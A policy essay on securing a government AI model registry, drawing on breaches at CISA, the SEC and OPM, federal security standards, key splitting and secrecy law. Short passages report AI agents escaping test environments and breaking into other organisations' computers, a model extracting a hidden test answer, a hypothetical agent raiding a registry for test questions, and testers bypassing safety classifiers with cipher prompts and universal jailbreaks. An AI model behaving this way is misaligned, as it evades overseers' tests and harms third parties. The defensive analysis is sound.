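The government lost the power to demand the plans when Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Site Security Plan (SSP) Revisions*. The filings were still in the system when the intruder got in almost six months later. CISA may have kept them in case Congress renewed the law, which would be understandable, but old plans can still be sensitive because a fence described in 2022 is probably still there in 2024.

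The same could happen to AI filings if Congress let the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme lapse after its seven years.

### Company results in test filings

Thieves may also find secrets in a part of a database that nobody considers secret. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, runs a filing system called EDGAR, and most of what companies file there soon becomes public. A company can send a test filing first to check that EDGAR will accept it. Some companies put real quarterly results in these tests before announcing them.

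According to the SEC (2019), a Ukrainian hacker got around EDGAR's login controls in 2016, copied test filings and passed them to traders. The SEC alleges that the traders used stolen results to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October, making at least $4.1 million. Clayton (2017), then the SEC's chair, told senators that the intruders had apparently exploited a flaw in EDGAR's custom software.

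Clayton heard about the intrusion only in August 2017, about ten months after the last of these trades, and announced it the following month. In *Testimony on “Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission”*, Clayton (2018) blamed technical and organisational failings for delays in recognising the intrusion and its seriousness.

The SEC then created the post of chief risk officer, tested its defences more often and examined EDGAR's source code for flaws. It also stopped asking for Social Security numbers and dates of birth on several forms because it had decided it didn't need them. In September 2018, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EDGAR System's Governance and Incident Handling Processes* made 14 recommendations for further improvement.

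An AI registry could easily have a similar weak spot. A developer might upload a draft with its full biology results to check that the portal accepts the file, so officials would need to protect drafts and test uploads as carefully as final filings. Thieves might want these files for stock trading rather than for making weapons or copying a model. If a filing revealed a week before launch that a company's new model was far better than its competitors', anyone trading technology shares could profit from it.

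The SEC also considered accepting some market-sensitive information later, when it would be worth less to a thief. This would work less well for AI, because officials want to hear about a dangerous model before its release, when the information is also worth most to a competitor or a trader.

### Eleven months inside the personnel office

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages hiring for the US government and at the time carried out most of its background checks, suffered a much greater loss. Thieves took personnel records on 4.2 million people and background-check records on 21.5 million. About 3.6 million people were in both groups, so the total was 22.1 million, according to GAO's *OPM Has Improved Controls, but Further Efforts Are Needed* (2017). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

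The stolen information covered people's relatives, finances, criminal histories and past addresses, and included the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people. The *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, adds that the background files could reveal drug use, alcohol abuse or mental health treatment. It quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said of the loss, "There's no fixing it." Victims can't change their fingerprints or relatives the way they could change a stolen password.

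The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) describes how officials missed the theft while they were watching another intruder. In March 2014, an outside party warned OPM that someone was taking data from its network. While officials monitored this intruder to learn more about the threat, he copied documents about the systems that held the background files. On 7 May, someone else logged in with a contractor's credentials. Twenty days later, OPM expelled the intruder it had been watching, unaware that the other one was there.

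The intruder using the contractor's account copied the background files that summer and the personnel records in December. The fingerprints apparently followed in March 2015. OPM discovered the intrusion on 15 April, 343 days after that login, when a security contractor noticed traffic to a suspicious web address.

ODNI believes that multifactor login, which requires something besides a password, would have stopped the intruder from returning. Even RAND's lowest security level includes this protection. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concludes that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from their inspector general.

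Even after such an embarrassing loss, OPM took years to make repairs. A government response team made 19 recommendations in September 2015, and OPM had completed 11 of them by May 2017. OPM considered another four complete, but GAO found that they needed more work. OPM had also gone at least 17 months without checking whether its fixes for at least seven recommendations worked. One of the systems GAO examined still stored its data unencrypted. By September 2018, OPM had carried out 51 of GAO's own 80 recommendations, according to WEIS Radio.

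The government arranged for the Defense Department to build and secure a new system for background checks. This was probably sensible, because the department already had strong protections that the new system could use. Similarly, it would be safer to put an AI registry in an agency that already keeps secrets well than to hope a new office will learn to. But an agency's reputation isn't enough. Hadfield and colleagues suggested the Department of Homeland Security as one possible home for their registry, and CISA is part of that department.

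An AI registry could restrict access to its files much more tightly than OPM. OPM had around 5,300 employees, conducted some 2.2 million investigations a year and served more than 100 agencies, so many people needed to use its files. There are few frontier developers, and a dozen officials might be able to handle everything they file.

That advantage would shrink if the registry relied heavily on outsiders, because each outside expert's account would add a password that a thief could steal. The intruder at OPM used a contractor's credentials, and two years after the discovery GAO found that OPM still wasn't ensuring comprehensive tests of the systems its contractors ran.

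### Newer attacks and newer attackers

After hackers attacked the US federal courts' electronic filing system in 2025, some courts required lawyers to file sealed documents on paper. Paper filing is slow, but it would burden an AI registry less than a busy court, because the registry might receive only a few dozen highly sensitive filings a year.

A registry that opens now also has to consider AI agents. Anthropic's test model submitted the visa applications itself, and the State Department learned of them because the company reported them, about two months after most had been submitted. The model filled in a public form, which doesn't show that it could have entered a confidential database. But the agents that escaped from test environments in summer 2026 broke into other organisations' computers, and a registry's computers would presumably be vulnerable too.

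GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a hidden answer in METR's tests. If a similar model learned during a safety test that a government registry's database held the questions, it might try to break in to get them, even if nobody had told it to.

The agent might bring back competitors' filings along with the test questions, giving the developer other companies' secrets that it hadn't asked for. The authority would need its own records of who opened each file. Without them, it might depend on the developer to notice what had happened and admit it.

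### Registries without a known breach

These cases don't show how likely a registry is to lose its files, since people remember them because something went wrong. Governments run many databases that never make the news, and a fair comparison has to include some of them, especially ones that a hostile state would like to read.

McKernon and colleagues describe two national databases in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees a registry of products that contain nuclear material, with information on their design, their safety and who may possess them. The Federal Select Agent Program keeps a database of organisations that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Each organisation reports which ones it handles, who has access and how it keeps them secure, much as an AI developer might report on its weights. Neither is a well-known case of a breached government database.

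The absence of a known breach is some evidence that a government can keep such records safe, but it is fairly weak. OPM had no known breach for the twenty months between July 2012, the earliest known intrusion into its network, and March 2014, when the warning about stolen data came.

Even if officials could be certain that nobody had ever broken into a registry, its clean record might be partly luck. A registry with a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) of going twenty years without one. A long clean record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it can't rule out a risk high enough to worry developers.

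Some breaches may also stay secret because no rule requires officials to announce them. CISA notified companies about the chemical database partly because the breach affected enough people and organisations to count as a major incident under federal law. An AI registry might cover only fifteen developers, so a theft from it could fall short of a threshold based on numbers alone, even if it were far more dangerous than the loss of a million email addresses. Other parts of federal law might require disclosure, but developers would be safer if the registry's own law required officials to warn them of a breach.

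### How much risk a registry adds

Thieves can also steal a security plan or a test transcript from the developer that wrote it. A registry should therefore be held responsible only for the additional risk of theft it creates.

Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance a year of having their full security plan stolen. A registry then collects copies of all ten plans and has a 2 per cent chance of having the whole set stolen. If these risks are independent, the results are as follows.

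| | Without the registry | With the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of plans stolen each year | 0.5 | About 0.7 |
| Chance of losing all ten plans in the same year | About 1 in 10 trillion | About 2 per cent |

The figures are invented, but they show why a registry can be a tempting target even if it is better protected than any developer. The average number of stolen plans rises by less than half, but the much bigger change is that a thief can now get them all at once, compare them and attack the company with the weakest defences.

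The calculation overstates how safe ten separate copies are. Developers use many of the same products, so a flaw in a remote-access device like the one at CISA could let a thief into several companies in the same week. Still, the thief would have to break into each company and find the right files, giving ten security teams a chance to notice.

The extra risk also depends on what the registry keeps. A thief might learn from a short summary of each developer's security whom to attack, but not how. CISA's database would have been much more useful to an attacker, because it held the analysis of each high-risk plant's weaknesses and its plan for fixing them.

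Officials would also use some filings much more often than others. They might need an emergency contact at any moment and would probably consult training compute figures every few weeks. They might read a developer's full network plan only once a year, during an inspection, but a thief could copy it from the registry at any time. If an inspector could read the plan at the developer's office, keeping a copy in the registry would not be worth that risk.

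## How to store the most sensitive filings apart from the public record

Officials will still want their own copies of some dangerous files, such as the transcripts behind a doubtful test result. US federal security rules give them a practical reason to build a separate system for these files rather than keep them in one well-guarded database with everything else.

### How one dangerous file raises the cost of the rest

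US federal agencies rate their unclassified information and computer systems under FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the standard.

An agency considers what would happen after a loss of confidentiality (someone reads the information without permission), integrity (someone improperly changes or destroys it) or availability (officials can't get to it when they need it). It gives each loss one of three ratings:

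- Low means limited harm, such as a minor financial loss.
- Moderate means serious harm, such as a significant financial loss, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries.
- High means severe or catastrophic harm, which may include deaths.

The standard writes the ratings together as a security category, or SC:

SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

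A transcript that contains working attack software might have this category:

SC transcript = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

A public list of registered models has no confidentiality to lose, which the standard marks as "not applicable" (NA). But a false entry could mislead buyers, and an outage could stop them from checking a model:

SC public list = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

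A system that holds several kinds of information takes the highest rating in each position, which NIST calls the "high water mark". If the registry kept the transcript and the list together, the result would be:

SC single registry = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

A companion standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006), gives the whole system the highest of these ratings, so a single "high" makes it high-impact. The agency must then start from the strictest of three sets of security controls, and it can't ask for a waiver. NIST uses the highest rating because the three kinds of loss are connected. For example, an intruder who can alter a password file can soon read everything else.

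If the public list were stored on its own system, that system would be only moderate-impact. Its confidentiality rating would be low, since a whole system can't be rated NA when even a public website has passwords to protect. The transcript would still need a high-impact system, but a dozen officials might use it, rather than everyone who looks up a model.

The sensitive filings need separate access controls as well as separate storage. Two folders on one server would achieve little if the same administrator's password opened both. NIST requires agencies to protect passwords and encryption keys as carefully as the most sensitive files on the system. If staff kept the keys to the transcripts on the ordinary system, a thief would only need to break into that system to get the keys.

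Even a seemingly harmless item, such as a phone number, can raise the rating. If officials couldn't find a developer's emergency number while its model was attacking a hospital, patients might die. That could justify a "high" rating for availability, which would make the whole system that stores the numbers high-impact. The agency could avoid that rating by giving its duty officer a printed copy of the numbers, so that an outage would do less harm.

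These ratings depend on judgement. In one of NIST's examples, the managers of a power plant calculate a low confidentiality rating for its control system. They then raise it to moderate because leaked details of how the system works could help an attacker. A registry should expect to make similar adjustments. State governments don't have to follow either standard, but NIST encourages them to consider both, so DIGIT could adopt them.

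### From arrival to deletion

Two American schemes already protect unclassified information similar to what an AI registry would hold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* covers details of how nuclear sites defend themselves, such as alarm layouts, patrol routes and the arrival times of armed guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Security* lists Safeguards Information as one of three kinds of information the agency protects, alongside classified information and other sensitive records.

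The other scheme covers security information that companies volunteer about vital systems. Its rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006). CISA runs the scheme, and in 2024 an intruder reached the agency's database of chemical plants.

A hypothetical example shows how these methods might work for AI. A developer called Alder Labs is about to release a model called Kestrel 2 and has to file a record with the registry.

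Alder Labs enters the ordinary fields in an online portal. It encrypts the transcripts with a public key on its own computers before uploading them. Only the restricted system can decrypt them, so someone who broke into the portal could not read the transcripts. Drafts and test uploads should be encrypted the same way.

Alder Labs could also send an encrypted drive by courier. Nuclear sites are allowed to send Safeguards Information by post or tracked delivery in two sealed envelopes. The inner envelope carries the warning, and the outer one is opaque and has no markings that reveal what is inside.

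The registry sends back a receipt with a tracking number and the fingerprint of each file, so both sides can later prove what Alder Labs filed. CISA's scheme also uses tracking numbers, and it protects information from the moment it arrives, before officials have decided whether it qualifies for protection. A registry should protect filings from the moment they arrive too.

Officials then sort the filing field by field. If they sorted whole documents, one page of attack software could keep most officials from reading a sixty-page report. Developers will be tempted to mark everything as highly sensitive, so the registry should set a default tier for each field and ask for a reason when a developer wants a stricter one. CISA can likewise declare that certain types of information always qualify for protection, so officials don't have to examine each submission. Under the nuclear rules, the first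 page of a protected document shows who decided it needed protection and when. This helps anyone who later needs to check whether the reason still applies.

The registry splits each record between its systems and links the parts with a random number. A descriptive label such as "BIO-ALDER-3" would reveal the subject and the company to anyone who saw a list of files. The public registration number should differ from the random number, or someone who stole the restricted labels could look them up online. Every model should also have a restricted record, even if it is almost empty, because otherwise having one would suggest that officials had found something alarming.

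### Who holds the keys

Encryption won't stop a thief who also gets the key. If only one official holds the key, someone could bribe her, and nobody can open the files when she is unavailable.

Cryptographers can split a key among five officials so that any three can open the files together. The key can be represented as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each official given a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two dishonest officials couldn't work out the key. Real systems apply the same idea using very large whole numbers.

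The table assumes that each holder has a 5 per cent chance a year of losing their share to a thief, that each is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, and that these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key in a year | Chance that officials can't open the files at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Two holders, with both needed | 0.25 per cent | 19 per cent |
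| Five holders, with any three needed | 0.12 per cent | 0.9 per cent |

With two holders, theft is much less likely but delays are more common. Having five holders improves both figures, but by less than the table shows if they all keep their shares on the same type of device and that device has a flaw.

In January 2026, NIST published its first call for methods of this kind, known as multi-party threshold schemes. Outside teams were still previewing their submissions in October, according to NIST's *News & Updates*. A registry that opens soon will therefore have to choose a method before NIST finishes comparing the submissions.

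A thief could also copy encrypted files now and wait for a quantum computer powerful enough to decrypt them. This matters for instructions that will still be dangerous in twenty years. NIST published a report on 27 October 2026 about moving to encryption designed to resist such computers. A new registry should use this encryption from the start, because re-encrypting files later wouldn't protect copies already stolen.

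### Reading, sharing and destroying the files

People who read Safeguards Information must normally pass an FBI criminal-record check and a background check, and must need the particular information for their work. Under the same rule, a biosecurity specialist at the registry could read Kestrel 2's biology transcripts but not its hacking ones. McKernon and colleagues suggest similar checks for people with access to models that could help with the gravest weapons, as the United States already requires for people who handle dangerous pathogens.

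The nuclear rules also govern how people work with the files. An authorised person must stay with them or lock them in a security container that doesn't identify its contents. Computers used for the files can't connect to any network that unauthorised people can use. Staff may use a laptop if they lock it away afterwards, and they must check that copiers don't keep pages in memory. These rules would be tedious in a large agency, but they are manageable for an AI registry that receives a few dozen restricted files a year.

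FIPS 200 requires agencies to be able to trace each user's actions, so readers can't share an account. The registry should log every file a reader opens, prints or copies, and store the log where readers can't edit it. If a reader who usually opens three files a month opens fifteen in one evening, the system should stop her and alert someone else.

Other agencies often need an answer to a specific question more than they need the file itself. If a health department asks whether Kestrel 2 can help someone make a particular toxin, a specialist at the registry could read the transcripts and reply in two sentences. When an agency must have the file, the registry needs rules that continue to apply after it shares the file. New York's law doesn't expressly provide such rules for the summaries DIGIT shares.

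Under CISA's scheme, a state that wants protected information normally signs an agreement to use every available legal defence if someone requests the files under its public-records law, and to punish employees who leak them. The state also can't share the files without CISA's permission, and CISA must get the company's written consent before giving it. Contractors' employees sign individual confidentiality agreements. The registry could add a deadline for the recipient to delete its copy and confirm the deletion in writing.

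Some secrets need to be kept longer than others. The schedule of a nuclear shipment stops being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment in the series. Details of a weakness at a nuclear plant may become public after the plant fixes it, but officials must first consider whether other plants have similar systems. An AI registry should likewise consider other developers' models before it releases details of a fixed weakness, since a prompt that no longer gets past Kestrel 2's safeguards might still work on a competitor's model.

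CISA's scheme has no comparable expiry date. Information loses its protection only if the company asks, or if officials find that it was already public when the company submitted it. That may reassure companies, but an AI registry with the same rule would have to keep protecting information long after it had stopped mattering. A fixed review date for each file would be better.

When officials no longer need a file, they should destroy every copy. Under the nuclear rules, paper counts as destroyed once it is in thoroughly mixed pieces no wider than a quarter of an inch. For encrypted files, the registry can destroy all the shares of the key, which makes even forgotten backups unreadable. It should give each file its own key, because destroying a shared key would make all the files unreadable. The registry can keep the tracking number, the fingerprint and a note of who authorised the deletion.

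### Twelve fields for Kestrel 2

The ratings below give confidentiality, integrity and availability in that order, with H for high, M for moderate and L for low. The figures are invented, and another official might reasonably choose different ratings.

| Field | Contents | Rating | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Kestrel 2, by Alder Labs | NA, M, M | Public | Buyers need to check that the model is registered |
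| Contacts | Three people and their phone numbers | M, M, M | Confidential | Officials may need them at night, but a criminal could threaten or impersonate them |
| Compute | 2.4 × 10^26 operations | M, M, L | Confidential, with a public range | The exact figure would help competitors |
| Headline scores | 71 per cent in coding and 41 per cent in biology | M, M, L | Coding score public; biology score confidential, with a public conclusion | A high biology score could attract people who want to misuse a model |
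| Scoring method | Twelve pages on attempts, tools and marking | M, M, L | Confidential, with a public outline | Readers need the outline to understand a score, but not every detail |
| Transcripts | Fifty chosen at random, while the developer keeps the rest | H, M, L | Restricted | Some contain working attack software |
| Test questions | The government's own biology questions | H, M, L | Restricted | A leak could help someone make a weapon and would ruin the test |
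| Security level | SL3, confirmed by an outside reviewer | H, M, L | Restricted | Every developer's level together would show a thief whom to attack first |
| Security plan | Not filed | None | Held by the developer | Officials need it only during an inspection |
| Fingerprint | A 32-byte code for the weights | L, M, L | Confidential | Officials must be able to trust it, but a leak would do little harm |
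| Incident report | A flaw that let a user get past the safeguards | H, M, M | Notice confidential; details restricted until the developer fixes the flaw | Officials need to act quickly, but the details could help others do the same |
| Weights | Not filed | None | Held by the developer | A thief with a copy could run the model |

The public and confidential systems would be moderate-impact, since neither holds anything with an H. Only the restricted system would be high-impact. If the registry put all ten filed items on one system, it would have to apply the strictest controls to all of them, even though only four have an H.

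Adding the weights to the restricted system would make a theft far worse, but the system's calculated rating would stay at high because FIPS 199 has no higher rating. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that a system with the top rating is safe enough to hold any kind of data.

Someone who looked up Kestrel 2 would see this page:

| Subject | Public entry |
|---|---|
| Model and developer | Kestrel 2, by Alder Labs; registration number 58213 |
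| Status | Registered; on the market since 3 May 2027 |
| Training compute | Between 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations |
| Coding test | 71 per cent, with one attempt at each task |
| Biological weapons | Tested; the developer concludes that the model is below its threshold |
| Outside security review in the past year | Yes |
| Material not shown | Full test methods, transcripts, test questions and security details |
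| Last comparison with the full record | 1 June 2027 |

Every model's page should have the same lines, in the same order, so that a missing line doesn't hint at a bad result.

### When harmless facts reveal a secret

Even a carefully written public page can reveal too much if readers combine it with other information that seems harmless on its own. People who handle secrets call this the mosaic problem.

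The compute range for Kestrel 2 is meant to hide the exact figure, but the registry could reveal it by publishing the total compute for all registered models each month, even without naming any of them. If Kestrel 2 is the only model to join in May, and the total rises from 6.00 × 10^27 to 6.24 × 10^27 operations, a competitor can subtract the first total from the second to find that Kestrel 2 used 2.4 × 10^26. The registry could prevent this by publishing the total once a year, after several models had joined, or by rounding it heavily.

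The date of an update can also reveal secrets. If a newspaper reports a mysterious break-in on 6 June and the registry updates Alder Labs' page on 9 June, readers may connect the two. The registry could update all its pages on the same day each month, except for urgent warnings.

The nuclear rules require anyone who removes protection from a document to take care that people can't combine it with other unprotected information to discover a secret, but they don't explain how to check this. A registry could give an analyst a day to try to work out a protected fact from the proposed page and public sources. The analyst could search company announcements, planning applications and job advertisements, using an AI model to help read them. This would catch obvious mistakes, but it couldn't account for what other companies publish later.

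An official could also use the mosaic argument to withhold almost anything, since any fact might reveal a secret when combined with others. The registry should require officials who make this argument to write down which secret they are protecting and which other facts would expose it if combined with the withheld information. An official who can't do this probably doesn't have a good reason to withhold the information.

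### When the public page becomes wrong

A public summary can also become inaccurate without anyone leaking or lying. Alder Labs might retrain Kestrel 2 in August and find that it now scores 63 per cent on the biology test, above the company's threshold of 60. The company promptly files the new result, and an official adds it to the confidential record. But the person who maintains the public website can't see that record, so the website still lists the model as below the threshold.

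Keeping the filings and the public record in separate systems makes it more likely that a public summary will misstate the filing. Software can prevent much of this by producing the simpler lines of the summary directly from the filing. For example, it could convert a compute figure of 2.4 × 10^26 into the published range and copy the coding score unchanged. For lines that need judgement, an official who can read both versions could choose from a few standard sentences. This official would also catch summaries that were out of date, or accurate but misleading.

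Marking a web page as "under review" whenever the confidential record changed would reveal to competitors and criminals that something had happened. Checking every page on the first working day of each month would avoid this, but an error could remain for about a month, which is too long if people are in danger.

In emergencies, a registry could follow CISA's rules, which let officials use protected information to write public warnings as long as they take appropriate steps to hide the company's identity and its business secrets. The registry could warn hospitals about a new kind of attack without naming Kestrel 2. If hospitals had to stop using Kestrel 2, the registry would have to name the model, and protecting people should then come before protecting the company's reputation.

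### Penalties for leaks

The nuclear penalties apply to the most people, because the law covers anyone who produces, receives or acquires Safeguards Information, whether or not they run a nuclear site. According to the NRC, even an accidental release can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

CISA's scheme is narrower. A federal employee who knowingly discloses protected information without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. These penalties don't cover state employees or contractors, so for them the scheme depends on the agreements they sign. CISA can also stop giving information to anyone who misuses it.

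The US chemicals law, in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade*, also provides for a fine or up to a year in prison for people who obtained protected information under the law and wilfully disclosed it to someone they knew wasn't entitled to it. The law exempts medical professionals, including first responders, for certain disclosures. An AI law could similarly protect an official who tells a hospital about a dangerous flaw during an attack.

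The penalty for leaking files from an AI registry should depend on what someone leaks. It might be reasonable to penalize everyone who acquires a restricted transcript with instructions for a weapon. But if the same rule covered an embarrassing test score, a journalist could face prosecution for a story that endangered nobody.

The threat of a year in prison will probably deter careless staff more than it deters spies. Stolen filings can be worth millions, as in the SEC case, and a foreign hacker may never be tried in an American court. Penalties should therefore supplement good storage, and companies also need to know quickly when that storage fails. CISA's rules require officials to tell a company about a leak of its information unless this would interfere with an investigation or harm security. A registry's law could copy this requirement almost word for word.

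A compulsory registry couldn't simply use CISA's scheme, though, because the scheme protects only voluntary submissions. The filings wouldn't qualify even if Congress put the registry in the Department of Homeland Security, as Hadfield and colleagues suggested it might. CISA's scheme also forbids agencies to use the information for unrelated regulation or in civil lawsuits without the company's consent. This encourages companies to be frank, but a registry exists partly so that officials can act on what they read. Congress would have to write new protections that let officials act on the filings.

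### What a restricted tier costs

The computers don't have to be expensive. If the nuclear rules are strict enough to protect information about a reactor's defences, a few laptops kept in a safe should be enough for reading most restricted filings.

Staffing costs more, because an office that splits its keys among five holders needs five trustworthy people, as well as specialists who can judge a biology transcript or a piece of attack software. Having some people do both jobs would weaken the separation between key holders and the people who read the files. Someone must also manage each of the seventeen areas that FIPS 200 covers, including training, backups, building security and emergency planning. Meeting all these needs would be hard for an office as new as DIGIT.

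Work also slows down. An official who notices a strange score on a Friday afternoon may have to wait until Monday for three key holders and a free laptop. That is acceptable for routine oversight, but an emergency needs a faster method. The nuclear rules normally require approved secure equipment to send protected information electronically, but they exempt reports of attacks. Similarly, a developer that discovers a theft of its weights should be able to phone the registry on an ordinary line.

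A state that can't afford a restricted tier has several options.

A registry can leave the most sensitive files with developers and send an inspector when necessary. This is the cheapest choice and may be the best for a small office, provided the state has a legal right to inspect.

Several states could share one restricted system. New York, California and Illinois have laws similar enough to make this plausible, and each could hold the keys to its own filings. They would pay for one secure room and one team of specialists instead of three of each. They would first need to agree on which state's public-records law applied, because a requester might otherwise choose the state with the weakest exemption. A shared system would be a more tempting target, though perhaps not by much, since the same few developers would file in all three states.

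The federal government could store the files for the states. It has experience protecting sensitive information, particularly in the Energy Department and other agencies that handle nuclear secrets. But states might hesitate to rely on an administration that is trying to override their AI laws. They could reduce the risk by encrypting the files before sending them and keeping the keys, so the federal host couldn't read them. They could also keep an encrypted copy elsewhere in case the host withdrew the service. Congress would still need to settle how federal public-records law applied to the files.

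Commercial cloud storage would be quicker to arrange, and FIPS 200 allows outside providers if the agency ensures their security is adequate. But Google and Microsoft both sell cloud storage and develop frontier models, so a state that used either would be storing other developers' secrets with a competitor. Here too, the state should encrypt the files, keep the keys, and decrypt the files only on its own machines.

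McKernon and colleagues want national registries to share information quickly across borders in an emergency. A small country without a restricted tier could ask a larger partner for its conclusion about a model instead of the transcripts. It would have to trust the partner's judgement, but it wouldn't hold dangerous files that could leak.

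## Who checks what is kept secret

Very few people will open a restricted filing. Everyone else has to trust that the developer wrote it honestly and that officials read it carefully.

Some people think confidentiality makes filings more honest. A developer that expects journalists to read its report will probably have lawyers remove anything embarrassing, and it may avoid tests that could go badly. Others worry that secrecy protects developers that file vague reports and officials who don't read them. Rights groups have a similar worry about the EU's secret entries on police systems.

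The best evidence for the first view is that developers have shown outsiders things they would not publish. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests). The testers found several ways past them, including requests written in cipher and "universal jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat safeguards on many subjects). The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first multi-company assessment of the risks of internal use.

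But these companies took part by choice, and might have refused if they had expected the testers to publish everything. A developer can't refuse to file with a compulsory registry, so the government doesn't need to promise secrecy to get a filing. The promise may still make developers more candid. Outsiders can't check this while filings are secret, because they would have to compare what a developer told officials with what it published about the same model.

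The best evidence for the second view comes from chemical regulation, where for decades companies could claim secrecy with little risk that anyone would check.

### How federal law judges a claim to secrecy

Anyone can request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone else and that is "privileged or confidential". The Act doesn't define "confidential", so the courts have had to define it.

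Under the leading test from 1974, a company's information was confidential if releasing it would make such information harder for the government to obtain in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. In 1992, a federal appeals court adopted a test that was easier to meet for information that companies supplied voluntarily. The agency could withhold it if the company didn't normally make it public. This distinction made some sense, because a company can stop volunteering information but must still file what the law requires.

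The Supreme Court rejected the 1974 test in 2019, in a case about food stamps. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. A trial judge found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade group appealed instead and won.

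The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that, under the new test, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Nobody has to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary, and the department thinks an agency can give one implicitly, for example by having long protected similar records.

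Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues would also have required "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests. Breyer thought the public should still be able to use the Act when business and government both prefer secrecy, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied for the majority that companies may need assurances before they cooperate with federal programmes.

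Suppose a federal registry promised confidentiality, and Alder Labs reported that it had skipped a safety test on Kestrel 2 because someone forgot to schedule it. The report would embarrass the company but be of little use to a competitor. If it counted as commercial information, the registry could probably withhold it under the majority's test, but embarrassment wouldn't be enough under Breyer's. His concern seems especially relevant to an AI registry, because officials who overlooked a bad filing would have their own reasons to keep it secret.

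The harm requirement may return in another form. Since 2016, the Act has allowed agencies to withhold information only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects. Pollack and Singh point out in *Foreseeable Harm* (2023) that the Supreme Court didn't consider this rule because the newspaper had made its request before 2016.

A registry can prevent many of these disputes by labeling every field on its form public or confidential before anyone files. The Department of Justice considers that information loses its confidential character when a company submits it if the agency said in advance that it would publish it. The government's own test questions would need a different exemption, because officials wrote them and didn't obtain them from a company.

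Congress can also exempt a whole category of records by law. An official who receives a request then has to decide only whether the record belongs to that category. New York uses this kind of blanket exemption for incident reports, and also for summaries of internal use if a court overlooks a wrong section number in the law. Developers know before they file whether a record will be exempt, but the exemption would cover even a summary that contained no secrets, and the law sets no end date for it.

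A blanket exemption can also be narrower than officials expect. The Department of Agriculture first argued that a food-stamp law protected the shops' figures. The trial judge agreed, but an appeals court held that the law didn't cover the figures, and the department had to rely on Exemption 4 instead.

An AI law could reasonably exempt security details, dangerous transcripts and test questions from disclosure as whole categories, since officials will almost never have a good reason to release them. Officials could judge requests for other filings case by case, and the law could require a developer who wants a filing kept secret to show that releasing it would cause some harm beyond embarrassment.

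### The chemical companies' secrets

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they make a new chemical. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office reported that about 95 per cent of these notices included information the company claimed was confidential. This doesn't prove that companies abused the system, because a notice counted even if only one detail was claimed as confidential. But an EPA study had found in 1992 that inappropriate claims were a widespread problem. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, describes the study as documenting a "rampant rise" in illegitimate claims during the law's first decade.

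Companies risked little by claiming that too much of their information was secret. EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. EPA chose claims that looked both doubtful and important, so the rest may have been sounder, but it didn't have the staff to check them.

The secrecy also kept useful information from other officials. EPA generally couldn't share confidential filings with the states, but Illinois studied some with the cooperation of EPA and the companies. GAO reports that the state's regulators found the toxicity data useful for deciding which substances to include in emergency plans. They also found companies that had apparently reported to EPA but failed to send the state information it required. EPA had little reason to check the filings for violations of Illinois law.

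Congress reformed the system in 2016. Companies now have to justify most claims when they file them. EPA has 90 days to review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims. A company whose claim is denied can appeal to federal court. Most claims expire after ten years unless EPA approves an extension.

EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* (CBI stands for confidential business information) gives the results for cases the agency received between June 2016 and April 2025.

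| EPA's decision on the claims it reviewed | Cases | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved all of them | 6,483 | 61 per cent |
| Denied all of them | 3,042 | 28 per cent |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11 per cent |

EPA rejected at least one claim in 39 per cent of the cases it decided. Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. Most companies could justify their secrecy, but more than 4,000 cases included a claim that failed. Some of these companies may have had a real secret but defended it badly. When EDF examined public files on new chemicals, it found that companies justified very few of their claims.

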